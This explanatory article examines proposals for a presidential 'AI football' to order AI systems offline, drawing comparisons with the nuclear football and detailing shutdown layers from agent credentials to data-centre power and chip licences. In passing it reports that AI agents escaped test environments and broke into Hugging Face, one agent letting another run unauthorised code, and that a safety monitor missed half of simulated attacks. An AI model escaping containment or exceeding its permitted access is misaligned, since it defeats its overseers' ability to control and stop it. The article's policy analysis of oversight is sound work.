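# The "AI football": proposals for a presidential switch to shut down AI systems in a crisis

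## What the proposal says and where it came from

The "AI football" is the idea that the President of the United States should have a portable means of ordering artificial intelligence systems offline in an emergency. The name comes from the nuclear football, the briefcase that accompanies the President and holds what he needs to authorise a nuclear strike. The idea is part of a wider debate about "kill switches", a loose term for any means of stopping an AI system quickly, whoever controls it. That debate intensified during 2026, after AI systems at more than one company broke out of their test environments and members of Congress began writing bills to require such switches. The presidential version is by far the least documented form of the idea.

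It is not clear who came up with the "AI football". A limited search, mostly of news coverage up to early December 2026, found no named person asking for one in their own words. Such a statement may well exist, but until it turns up there is no reason to attribute the phrase to Donald Trump, the heads of the AI companies or anybody else, and there is no original text to consult about what the device would do.

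So anyone who uses the phrase has to fill in most of the details, including which systems would go offline (one company's newest model, every large model in the country, or anything running on an AI chip), what would have to happen first, and who would carry out the order. The broader kill-switch debate has the same gaps. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, described experts in September still working out what an emergency stop would entail and who would decide to use it. A month later Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, called it dangerously unclear who pulls the trigger, what the trigger shuts off and when pulling it is justified.

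The closest thing to a fully developed proposal is *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026), by Rob Wasinger, a State Department liaison in the first Trump administration, and Jianli Yang, a fellow at the Center for the National Interest. They addressed it to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to recommend federal policy on advanced AI. Wasinger and Yang ask for a national early-warning system, a way to shut down dangerous computing in the United States, and a way to cut American networks off from dangerous AI abroad.

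Wasinger and Yang's shutdown plan specifies some details that the football idea leaves open. It would apply to the most powerful systems, which depend on large data centres, and only when somebody independent has verified an imminent existential threat that leaves no safer alternative. Operators would carry out the order and would have a legal duty to keep the equipment ready, and the chips would be built so that they could be disabled remotely. But Wasinger and Yang never use the word "football", and they say they do not want to give presidents "unrestricted power to black out America's data centers". They want Congress to fix the triggers and the authorities in advance, with rapid "independent authorization", later review by courts and Congress, and automatic expiry. They don't say who would give the authorisation. An AI football would give that role to the President, which is close to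 what they are trying to avoid.

### The idea before the phrase

Off-switches were linked to the presidency before the 2026 scares. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the US government to make off-switches mandatory, citing the need to protect the presidency from loss of control. "Loss of control" means a situation in which an AI system acts harmfully against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop it. This early version treated the President as someone to protect, and a switch could do that no matter who operated it, including an engineer at the AI company.

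A year later, in April 2026, Trump was asked about an AI kill switch and answered "there should be". His answer left open who would build the switch, who would hold it and what it would stop. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that Trump was "exactly right". He pointed to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had found previously unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser during testing before its release.

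Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that a June presidential memo barred companies from disabling AI models they had deployed to the military. The memo addresses the risk of a company shutting off AI that the government uses. A person could consistently hold that companies must not switch off the military's AI and that the President should be able to switch off everyone else's, but that position is about who controls AI and has little to do with making it safer.

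In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More people then called for kill switches, but Trump moved away from the idea. His remarks in September were inconsistent.

- Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) carried his reassurance about robots, that we "always have something to stop them".
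- Speaking by phone to a technology summit in Los Angeles in the middle of the month, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. In the same remarks he allowed that "we have to be careful", then added that this did not mean stopping an industry.
- On social media he wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a line that Novak (2026), in *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI*, set against his failure to press Xi Jinping and the AI company heads for safeguards when he had them all at a state dinner.
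- At the United Nations on 22 September he rejected calls to regulate AI as a "globalist scheme", as Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, reported.

That month, Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy. *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (Miller, 2026) quotes the Democrat Elizabeth Warren blaming Republican inaction on Trump's stance that AI is not a problem. Warren opposes Trump and has reason to blame him, but his speeches that month make her explanation easy to believe.

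These positions conflict. Trump endorsed a kill switch in April, but by September he opposed the sort of rule that would get one installed. If there should be a kill switch, then presumably there isn't an adequate one yet. But if there is always something to stop the machines, nobody needs to build a switch, and if the danger is a hoax, there is nothing to stop. Trump may like the switch and dislike only the regulation, and want a strong President to have a button of his own. However, his line about a strong and smart President mentions no button, and without a rule, the owners of private data centres may or may not install switches.

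Since then, the administration has focused mostly on reporting and auditing. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to IBTimes UK. In early December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*, a Czech article drawing on Reuters, reports that the companies promised internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee that would first meet by 31 January 2027. The article does not mention a presidential switch.

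### What there is to switch off

The AI systems that the switch would shut down are mostly built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. The resulting file of numbers is called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the file can be copied like any other. Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, which makes the model "open-weight", while others guard them closely. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, as Claude Mythos was when Aguirre wrote about it.

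When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone usually sends the text over the internet to servers that the AI company owns or rents, rather than running the model itself. Software there checks the user's account, may screen the request for forbidden uses, and passes it to one of many running copies of the model. Each copy occupies the memory of a group of specialised chips in a data centre, a large building full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling, and generally with backup generators. The model converts the text into numbers and computes which fragment of a word is likely to come next, then adds that fragment and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The servers then send the answer back to the phone. The next question, a second later, may go to a copy in a different building, possibly in a different country.

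No single machine is the model. Closing a customer's account stops only that customer, while stopping a group of chips stops everyone whose requests go to those chips. The company can then send those requests elsewhere unless it has also agreed or been told to stop.

A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it take actions. The program that connects them, called the harness, works as a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools, such as ones for running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. The model replies with text specifying which tool to use and how. The harness carries out that step, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. The harness also stores notes between steps, which serve as the agent's memory.

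A harness can run on a laptop or a rented server in one state and call a model in another. It can do nothing useful without a model to call, but if that harness stops, the model goes on serving everyone else, including other agents.

People who favour an AI kill switch can mean quite different things. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover both an emergency shutdown under human control and a permission setting that cuts off an AI system's internet access. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, already has a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which according to Axios acts on the resources that agents need to keep running. Such a tool, which a company's IT department might use on an ordinary weekday, is very different from a briefcase that accompanies the President.

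### Three claims in one phrase

A person who says the President should have an AI football is claiming that somebody is able to switch off a dangerous AI system, that the government should be able to order this, and that the President should hold that power personally. Each claim matters only if the one before it is true, but support for one is not support for the next. People who talk about kill switches often shift from one claim to another.

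Bill Gates and Helen Toner disagree about the technical claim. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the whole discussion is confused. In an NBC interview that Giella cites, he said that AI systems are "not yet" able to seize computers on their own and resist being turned off, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. On this view, AI is easy to switch off at present, so a law about it solves nothing. Toner is a former OpenAI board member who now runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports her view that emergency overrides at several layers would help with some problems, but that no single switch will fix them all, because AI systems can run on computers outside US jurisdiction or outside the control of whoever wants to stop them.

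Gates and Toner can both be right. Gates has in mind a model that runs only in its developer's own data centres, which the developer can stop. Toner is worried about copies running elsewhere, and for those Gates's position depends heavily on his qualifier "not yet".

A switch also helps only if somebody notices the danger. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. People designed these attacks for the test, so the rate in ordinary use could be better or worse, but half is a lot to miss. In this light, Gates's preference for monitoring looks stronger than his remark about nontechnical people.

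The Future of Life Institute's 2025 request and Kennedy's bill were about making sure that an off-switch exists. Wasinger and Yang also want the government to have the authority to use it. The argument for that authority is that a company losing money by the minute, or one that doesn't believe its system is dangerous, may not act in time. Wasinger and Yang concede that abuse is a real possibility, but they argue that law and oversight constrain other dangerous powers and can constrain this one.

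*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. It adds that current proposals focus on who should decide to shut a system down and neglect how to carry out the decision. A briefcase for the President would have the same flaw, because it would speed up the decision but not the shutdown itself.

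The claim that the President should hold the power personally has the least support. There is a reasonable argument that an AI emergency might unfold in hours, and that one elected person can decide faster than a committee and is answerable to voters. But someone other than the President could also decide quickly. The leading House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the authority to intervene to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The President would still have influence because all three work for him.

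Trump's line about the strong and smart President is the closest anyone in these sources comes to arguing for personal control. The argument rests entirely on the President's qualities, so Trump's other remarks are relevant. Within a single year, he said both that there should be a kill switch and that the danger was a hoax. If he had been carrying an AI football in July, its usefulness would have depended on which of those he believed at the time.

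## What the nuclear football does and how far the comparison holds

The nuclear football is a heavy briefcase of papers and communications equipment, with no launch button. Together with a code card that the President carries separately, it lets him prove his identity to the Pentagon and choose among attack plans that military officers drew up in advance. Carrying out the attack then depends on radio links, missile crews and submarines. An AI football would need its own versions of these.

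### From emergency papers to strike plans

Presidential control of nuclear weapons predates the briefcase and began as a way to restrain the military. After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, US forces planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August. When President Truman learned of this, he told his commanders to use no more atomic weapons without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, 2025, *A Sobering Duty*).

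The briefcase dates from the Eisenhower administration. *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025) credits the idea to Edward Beach, a White House military aide. In 1956 Eisenhower's officials began drafting emergency orders for the President to sign in a crisis, including a proclamation of national emergency, a suspension of the right to challenge detention in court, and provisions for a censorship office. The President needed to have these papers close by. A photograph from July 1957 shows a naval aide carrying an early version of the case across the White House lawn during a civil defence exercise.

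So the first football was as much for governing the country after an attack as for ordering a nuclear strike, although it also held documents authorising the emergency use of nuclear weapons. The strike plans came later. Soviet long-range missiles cut the time between warning and impact to minutes, and in the early 1960s the US military produced its first unified nuclear war plan, which would have launched thousands of weapons at once. President Kennedy and his defence secretary found this too rigid and had it split into separate options. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, condensed those options into a handbook for the President. The booklets in the case used cartoons and colour schemes to make the options and their estimated casualties easier to follow.

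Kennedy also wanted to know how he would give the order. In January 1962 his naval aide wrote down his questions for the Joint Chiefs, which appear in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018). Kennedy asked whether he could order a strike without consulting anybody, what he would say when he rang the war room, and how the person who answered would know it was him. Anyone designing an AI football would have to answer the same questions. After Kennedy met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the White House arranged random drills so that the war room could practise setting up a call with him.

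By 1963 people in the White House were calling the case the football, but nobody has established why. The Nuclear Museum repeats a popular story that the name came from a war plan called "Dropkick". Burr has found no such plan, and the only reference he can find is a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

### What the aide carries

The nuclear football is a case officially called the Presidential Emergency Satchel. It weighed about 30 pounds in 1963 and about 45 by the 1990s. A military aide carries it and stays near the President. Photographs published by the National Security Archive (2023) show majors, lieutenant colonels and naval officers taking it to George W. Bush's ranch, the Korean border and the Maya ruins at Chichén Itzá.

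The football's current contents are secret. Burr is confident that they include the basic strike options and the emergency orders. According to reports he cites, the case also has communications gear, shielding against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and a tablet with satellite links to the warning systems. News stories often say that it holds the launch codes as well, but the National Security Archive thinks this may be wrong, because the Pentagon tightly controlled those codes. The case did contain the information a President needed to identify himself to the war room.

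The emergency orders are a closer model for an AI shutdown than the strike plans, though they get less attention. Officials of the time called some of them "of doubtful legality" and "even illegal", according to the National Security Archive's *The Presidential “Football” From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023). The White House kept revising them for decades. *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that there were 56 by 2008, and that at least one was meant to implement a wartime law that lets the President close or seize facilities for "wire communication". The Brennan Center worries that a President could stretch those words to cover the internet.

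If that order still exists and is carried in the football, the President may already have a draft for shutting down communications networks close at hand. It would be much more like an AI shutdown order than a plan to bomb Russia is, because both orders would instruct American companies about equipment on American soil. As far as the public record shows, no President has ever used one of these documents.

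The President identifies himself with a laminated code card, which officials call the biscuit. Jimmy Carter left his card in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, and Bill Clinton lost his. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Reagan was separated from his card during surgery, and it turned up in a shoe. The aide with the football was left behind at the hotel where the shooting happened.

None of these lapses gave a stranger control of the arsenal. A former head of the White House communications office compared the system to a dollar bill torn in half, with one half at the Pentagon and the President's half worthless until it is matched with the other. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022), a heavily censored report on what would happen if the football were lost or stolen, includes, as a section heading, the assurance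 that compromised materials cannot launch nuclear weapons. The more likely harm from a lost card is that a President can't promptly prove who he is.

A second football follows the Vice President, in case the President dies or cannot serve. Lyndon Johnson returned his as Vice President, and when Kennedy was killed in Dallas, an Army warrant officer had to rush the President's case to the hospital room where Johnson was sitting. The practice became routine after Carter assigned a football to Walter Mondale and later administrations did the same for their Vice Presidents. On 6 January 2021, a Coast Guard officer carried the second football down a staircase behind Mike Pence as they fled the mob in the Capitol.

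### How a strike order travels

The briefcase is one small part of what the military calls nuclear command, control and communications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) defines this as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out, whatever the circumstances. The following account of the response to an incoming attack draws on Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, and on the Congressional Research Service.

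1. Warning systems detect what looks like an attack, and military officers assess whether it is real.
2. The President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain his options.
3. He chooses one of the prepared plans. If there is time, he can ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up another.
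4. He gives the codes on his card to officers at the Pentagon, who confirm that he is the President.
5. His decision goes out to the forces as an emergency action message, an authenticated order in a standard form.
6. The crews confirm that the message is valid and launch the weapons.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. The other steps would use up some of this time, and some analysts think the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. He could also wait, because US submarines would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later. US policy allows him to use nuclear weapons first, so he can also start at the third step even if nobody has attacked.

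The advisers in the conference have no veto. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. He could help authenticate the order and make sure the President understood what it would do.

It is doubtful that a President would understand much in ten minutes. Bill Gulley, who ran the White House Military Office, wrote in 1980 that most presidents had shown little interest in the football, and he mocked the idea that it was an "ever ready Answer Box". The military tried and failed to get Johnson to rehearse a nuclear decision, and no President took part in such an exercise until Carter.

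### One person's decision

The President has sole authority over nuclear weapons, meaning he can give a valid order to use them without anyone else's consent. According to *A Second Grip on the Nuclear Football*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, no statute limits or regulates this power. It isn't settled whether Congress could pass one that did.

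The usual argument for sole authority is speed. If missiles are half an hour away, the President can't wait for a vote, and even those who want reform mostly accept this. Defenders add that an enemy who knows the President can answer at once is less likely to attack. But this argument covers only the response to an attack. A President considering using nuclear weapons first, in a war that has already lasted weeks, has time to consult others.

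The other argument is civilian control. In 1994 Boris Yeltsin suggested to Clinton that both countries get rid of their footballs, since modern communications made it pointless to carry a briefcase around. Clinton resisted because he thought the case was a useful symbol that only an elected civilian could make the decision. That was a reasonable point, and Truman had made it in 1945. However, civilian control only requires that the President's consent be necessary, so a rule that also required a second civilian's agreement would keep the generals just as far from the decision. Kennedy said a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis that logic gave no reason for the President to have this power, and that "history had given him this power".

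Critics worry first that the President might act on a false warning or misread a real one, with almost no time to check. He might also be unfit to decide. The codes confirm that the caller is the President, but not whether he is drunk, ill or losing his mind. A planned absence is easier to deal with. Yeltsin temporarily handed control of Russia's nuclear weapons to his prime minister when he had surgery, but a president who doesn't know that his judgement is failing won't make such an arrangement.

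The main safeguard against a malicious or reckless President is that members of the military must obey only lawful orders. The Congressional Research Service expects that officers who doubted a strike's legality would consult the President and get him to change the order, and that an outright refusal is less likely. That may be adequate for a badly drafted order, but it offers little protection against a determined President who has already picked a plan that military lawyers approved years ago.

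Most of the proposed reforms would not require a second person to approve the President's order. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced in every Congress since 2016 would require Congress to declare war before the President could launch a nuclear first strike. A weaker bill would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. In 2019 Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, the co-chairs of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposed set procedures for the President to consult his officials and Congress. Consultation is easier to accept than a veto, but the President could still ignore the advice.

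Other reforms would involve more officials in the decision, to stop the President from rushing it. Their effect would depend heavily on which officials were included. If a cabinet secretary refused, the President could fire him and ask his deputy. The Vice President would be harder to bypass because the President cannot dismiss him, and he already has a briefcase. None of these reforms has passed, and Burr expects none to pass soon. The debate over who should be able to order an AI shutdown is starting from scratch and could end differently.

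### Always and never

The codes on the President's card confirm who is giving the order, but they do not unlock the weapons. Many American nuclear weapons have a separate coded lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. The crew receives those numbers only with a valid order. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely out of concern that allied troops or a rogue officer might get hold of a weapon stationed in Europe and use it without an order.

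Both rest on a requirement that nuclear engineers call "always/never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. In its handbook on nuclear matters, the Department of Defense calls for a command system that ensures authorised use under all threats and prevents accidental or unauthorised use, theft and loss of control. Strategic Command measures part of the "always" requirement. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes an instruction for measuring the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to launch.

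The two halves conflict. A lock makes a stolen weapon less dangerous, but it also stops the rightful owner from using the weapon if an attack cuts off headquarters before the code goes out. Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack could kill the President before he gave an order, so he authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and could not reach him. That made retaliation more certain, but for years it was a secret exception to the rule that only the President decides.

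An AI kill switch would face the same tension. It has to work for the proper official but not for a hacker, a foreign government or a junior official with bad information. A system that can stop every large data centre in the country on command would be an attractive target. Engineers could add more checks to keep intruders out, but each one might fail or cause delay in a real emergency.

### Where the comparison holds

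No presidential procedure for shutting down AI systems is public, though a secret one may exist. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on how AI companies generally run their systems.

| Function | In the nuclear system | Does AI have a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared options | A handbook of strike plans with estimated consequences | None in public. Somebody would first have to settle what each option covers and work out what it would break. |
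| Authentication | A code card that Pentagon officers check | Easy to build. Digitally signed messages, which software companies already use, would do most of the job. |
| A survivable link | A dedicated network that is supposed to work during and after an attack | Weak. Telephones and the internet reach the data centres, but a serious AI attack might disrupt both. |
| A trained chain of command | Officers and crews who rehearse and are subject to military law | Partial. Companies have engineers on call who can stop a service, but they answer to their employer. |
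| Equipment the government owns | Weapons, launch systems and most of the communications | Mostly missing. Private companies own most of the chips and buildings, though the government can switch off what it runs itself. |

An AI football would most closely match the nuclear one in authentication, which is most of what the nuclear football does. The government could issue the President with an AI code card fairly quickly. The comparison is weaker for the supporting systems and trained staff, which cost money and take years to develop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the President's nuclear authority, and the Pentagon is now replacing many of them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says that the Air Force alone owns more than 100. The staff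 also need practice. The Pentagon's command centre holds regular exercises, and the Joint Staff keeps monthly records of how often its emergency conference calls connect. AI companies and the White House seem unlikely to do this every month for an emergency that may never come, unless a law requires it.

Even if every part of the nuclear system had an AI counterpart, an AI order would differ from a nuclear one because it stops something already running rather than starting something. If the communication link breaks, a missile stays in its silo because it needs a valid message to launch, but an AI system keeps running. The nuclear system's official functions also include terminating an operation and disabling weapons, but its weapons normally sit idle, which makes the "never" half much easier. To get the same effect with AI, engineers would have to build systems that stop by themselves unless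 somebody keeps giving them permission to run.

Partial success is also worth less in an AI shutdown than in a nuclear strike. If nine in ten missiles launch, the President has carried out most of the strike, but if nine in ten copies of a dangerous model stop, the remaining copies may continue to do the same harm and may multiply if they can reach more computers. However, a company can usually restart a model it shut down by mistake, while nobody can recall a missile. A mistaken shutdown order would therefore do far less harm than a mistaken launch order, though a President might give it more readily for that reason.

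The people who would carry out the order also differ. A missile crew is under military command, has trained for one task, and is legally obliged to carry out a lawful order from the proper authority. Data centre staff are private employees who can ask their manager, call the company's lawyers or resign, and the President cannot court-martial them. This makes an AI order slower and less certain, but it also gives several people outside the government a chance to object, which is a check the nuclear system lacks. Wasinger and Yang's plan would remove some of that freedom by giving operators a legal duty to act. Without such a law, an engineer told by the White House to cut off thousands of customers would probably, and rightly, ask to see the legal authority first.

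## What "taking AI offline" can mean

Even if the White House has the legal authority to order an AI system offline, engineers still need to know what to switch off. The order could mean closing one customer's account, withdrawing a model from public use, or cutting power to a data center. Closing an account takes seconds and few people notice, whereas cutting power to a data center stops many services unrelated to the emergency.

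### Throttling, suspension, shutdown and deletion

The order must also specify how completely the system should stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists a range of measures that regulators should consider so that the response matches the danger. The mildest is throttling, or slowing a system down, for example by limiting how many requests it answers or how many chips it may use. A company could also disable a single capability, or move customers to an earlier version of the model.

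The bill lists suspension and shutdown separately but defines neither. In ordinary engineering use, a suspension temporarily stops a system but leaves everything in place for a quick restart. A shutdown ends the running copies, so the model must be reloaded from its stored weights before anyone can use it again.

Deletion means destroying the weights. The bill would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve them, along with the records of what the system did. This seems right. Investigators need the weights to find out why a model misbehaved, and a mistaken deletion would be very expensive because the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Deletion would prevent anyone from restarting or stealing the model, but only if the company found every copy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that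 after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company "quarantined" the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible. Presumably that meant locking them away from the people and programs that could run them.

### From one agent to the whole internet

The table lists the stops from narrowest to widest. The times are rough estimates based on how companies generally run such systems, measured from when someone with the right access agrees to act.

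| What stops | Who does it | How long it takes | How to reverse it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's session and credentials | The business running the agent | Seconds to minutes | Issue new credentials and restart the task | Work that depends on the agent |
| One model's public service | The developer's engineers | Minutes to hours | Turn the service back on | Every product built on that model |
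| All of a company's models, including internal use and training | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Hours | Reload the weights and resume training from the last saved copy | The company's own research, and any security work that uses its AI |
| A data centre's network links | Network staff or telecoms carriers | Minutes to hours | Reconnect the links | Every other online service in the building |
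| A data centre's power | Staff on site, since a utility controls only the grid supply | Minutes on site, or days if only the utility acts | Restore power and restart in stages | Everything in the building, including the cooling |
| The AI chips | Whoever issues their operating licences | Hours to days under most proposed designs | Issue new licences | All work on those chips, harmless or not |
| The internet | Thousands of separate network operators | Unknown | Reconnect one network at a time | Payments, many phone calls and much of the government's own communication |

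To stop a single agent, an operator halts the harness and then revokes the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. MuleSoft's tool can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios. Stopping only one agent is easier if each has its own identity, as Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If ten agents share one employee's password, revoking it stops all ten and locks out the employee too.

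Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has sent to another system, which may still carry it out after the agent stops. The article also reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency stop may need to stop the agents' processes and also cut their links to the infrastructure running their models. The centre published that advice on 20 August and is still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

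A developer can withdraw a model from the public by setting the servers that receive requests to refuse any for that model or pass them to an older one. A government order can lead to a full shutdown without asking for one. In June 2026, an order to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in effect shut both down worldwide because the company couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

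A company can end public access to a model without stopping inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers. Its own staff and agents can keep using the model after it is removed from the company's website. The agents in the July attack came from internal tests, so closing ChatGPT to the public would have disrupted many users without stopping those agents.

A company-wide stop therefore has to include internal tests, the agents that staff use for their own work, and training. Engineers normally save a copy of a partly trained model at intervals, so they can halt a training run and resume it later, losing only the work since the last copy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on models meant for release. The company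 kept its largest planned run on hold, and many research jobs involving Astra, its next major model, also stayed paused until they met a tougher security standard. Because OpenAI planned this selective pause itself, it gives little indication of how quickly the company could stop everything. The House bill's list of emergency actions doesn't mention training.

Disconnecting a single data centre from the network may be simple. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and that "you literally unplug a cable". A large data centre has several cables, often from different carriers, and staff would more likely disable the connections on the routers. The chips inside would keep running, so a model could no longer attack Hugging Face but could still damage other machines in the same building. Engineers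 who normally manage those machines remotely would also lose access unless they had a separate connection or went to the site.

### Why the batteries matter

If a utility disconnects a data centre from the grid, the computers inside will probably keep running. Batteries supply the servers for the few minutes it takes the generators to start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel, and lorries can bring more. This backup power works the same way whether the cut is accidental or ordered by the president. The Indian Express (2026) lists these backup systems among the reasons an AI kill switch would be hard to build.

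So someone on site also has to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries, or use the emergency power-off control that many data centres have for fires. Even if Congress closed the legal gap that Colgan and colleagues found, the main effect of an order sent only to the utility would be to switch data centres to their diesel generators.

Even a successful power cut is a crude way to stop a model, because it erases the work in the chips' memory but leaves the weights intact on the storage drives. If the power comes back and the software restarts automatically, the model may start running again without anyone deciding that it should.

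Shutting down a data center also stops every other service running there. An executive at ThoughtSpot, a data-analysis company, argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that businesses run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure, so shutting everything down to stop one bad agent could do more harm than the agent. He would rather revoke that agent's access. ThoughtSpot sells software to those businesses and would suffer in a broad shutdown, but his advice is good as long as the operator knows which agent is responsible and still controls its access.

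Shutting down the internet would be the most drastic step and a poor way to stop AI. The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer calls stopping AI on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". Even if a shutdown succeeded, models would still be running inside their data centres, and the officials trying to coordinate the response would lose much of their own communication. Some systems also have no American operator to instruct.

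### What companies can do now

OpenAI's current emergency procedure relies on on-call staff, who have 30 minutes after one of the most severe system alerts to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Stopping when in doubt is sensible, since an engineer who had to prove the danger first might wait too long. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

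Thirty minutes is a long time for software. During the July attack, one agent gave another six minutes to run unauthorised code. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not have to wait for a person. It told 31 members of Congress the same thing on 2 September, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*. If OpenAI sets the threshold for "severe" too low, the procedures will keep halting harmless work, and staff will be tempted to weaken them.

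According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether automated systems can spot sabotage than on shutting models down automatically, though it can stall risky actions and alert its staff.

Both companies could act long before a President had finished his first briefing. A presidential order would matter mainly if a company had missed the problem, lost control of its systems or didn't want to stop. Vermeer thinks the last is a serious possibility.

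### Chip operating licences

A chip operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which an AI chip would not run. The authority that issues the licences could stop the chips by not renewing their licences, whereas every stop described so far requires somebody to act.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licences in January 2024, mainly to stop smugglers from supplying American AI chips to China. Its report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, called for a security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current licence if it needed one. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as software companies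 do for paid programs.

A chip recognises a genuine licence by its digital signature. The regulator holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to produce a signature for each licence. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anybody changes the licence after the regulator signs it, the check fails.

The engineer James Petrie worked out a version that would need only new firmware. In Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the chip goes through these steps:

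1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence. This is a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the pulse that paces the chip's work.
2. It checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. The last check stops an owner from using a licence twice.
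3. If everything is in order, it records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up the licence in just under a week, and a 24-hour licence for the same chip would allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ cycles. If the owner switches the chip off early, the unused cycles are lost.

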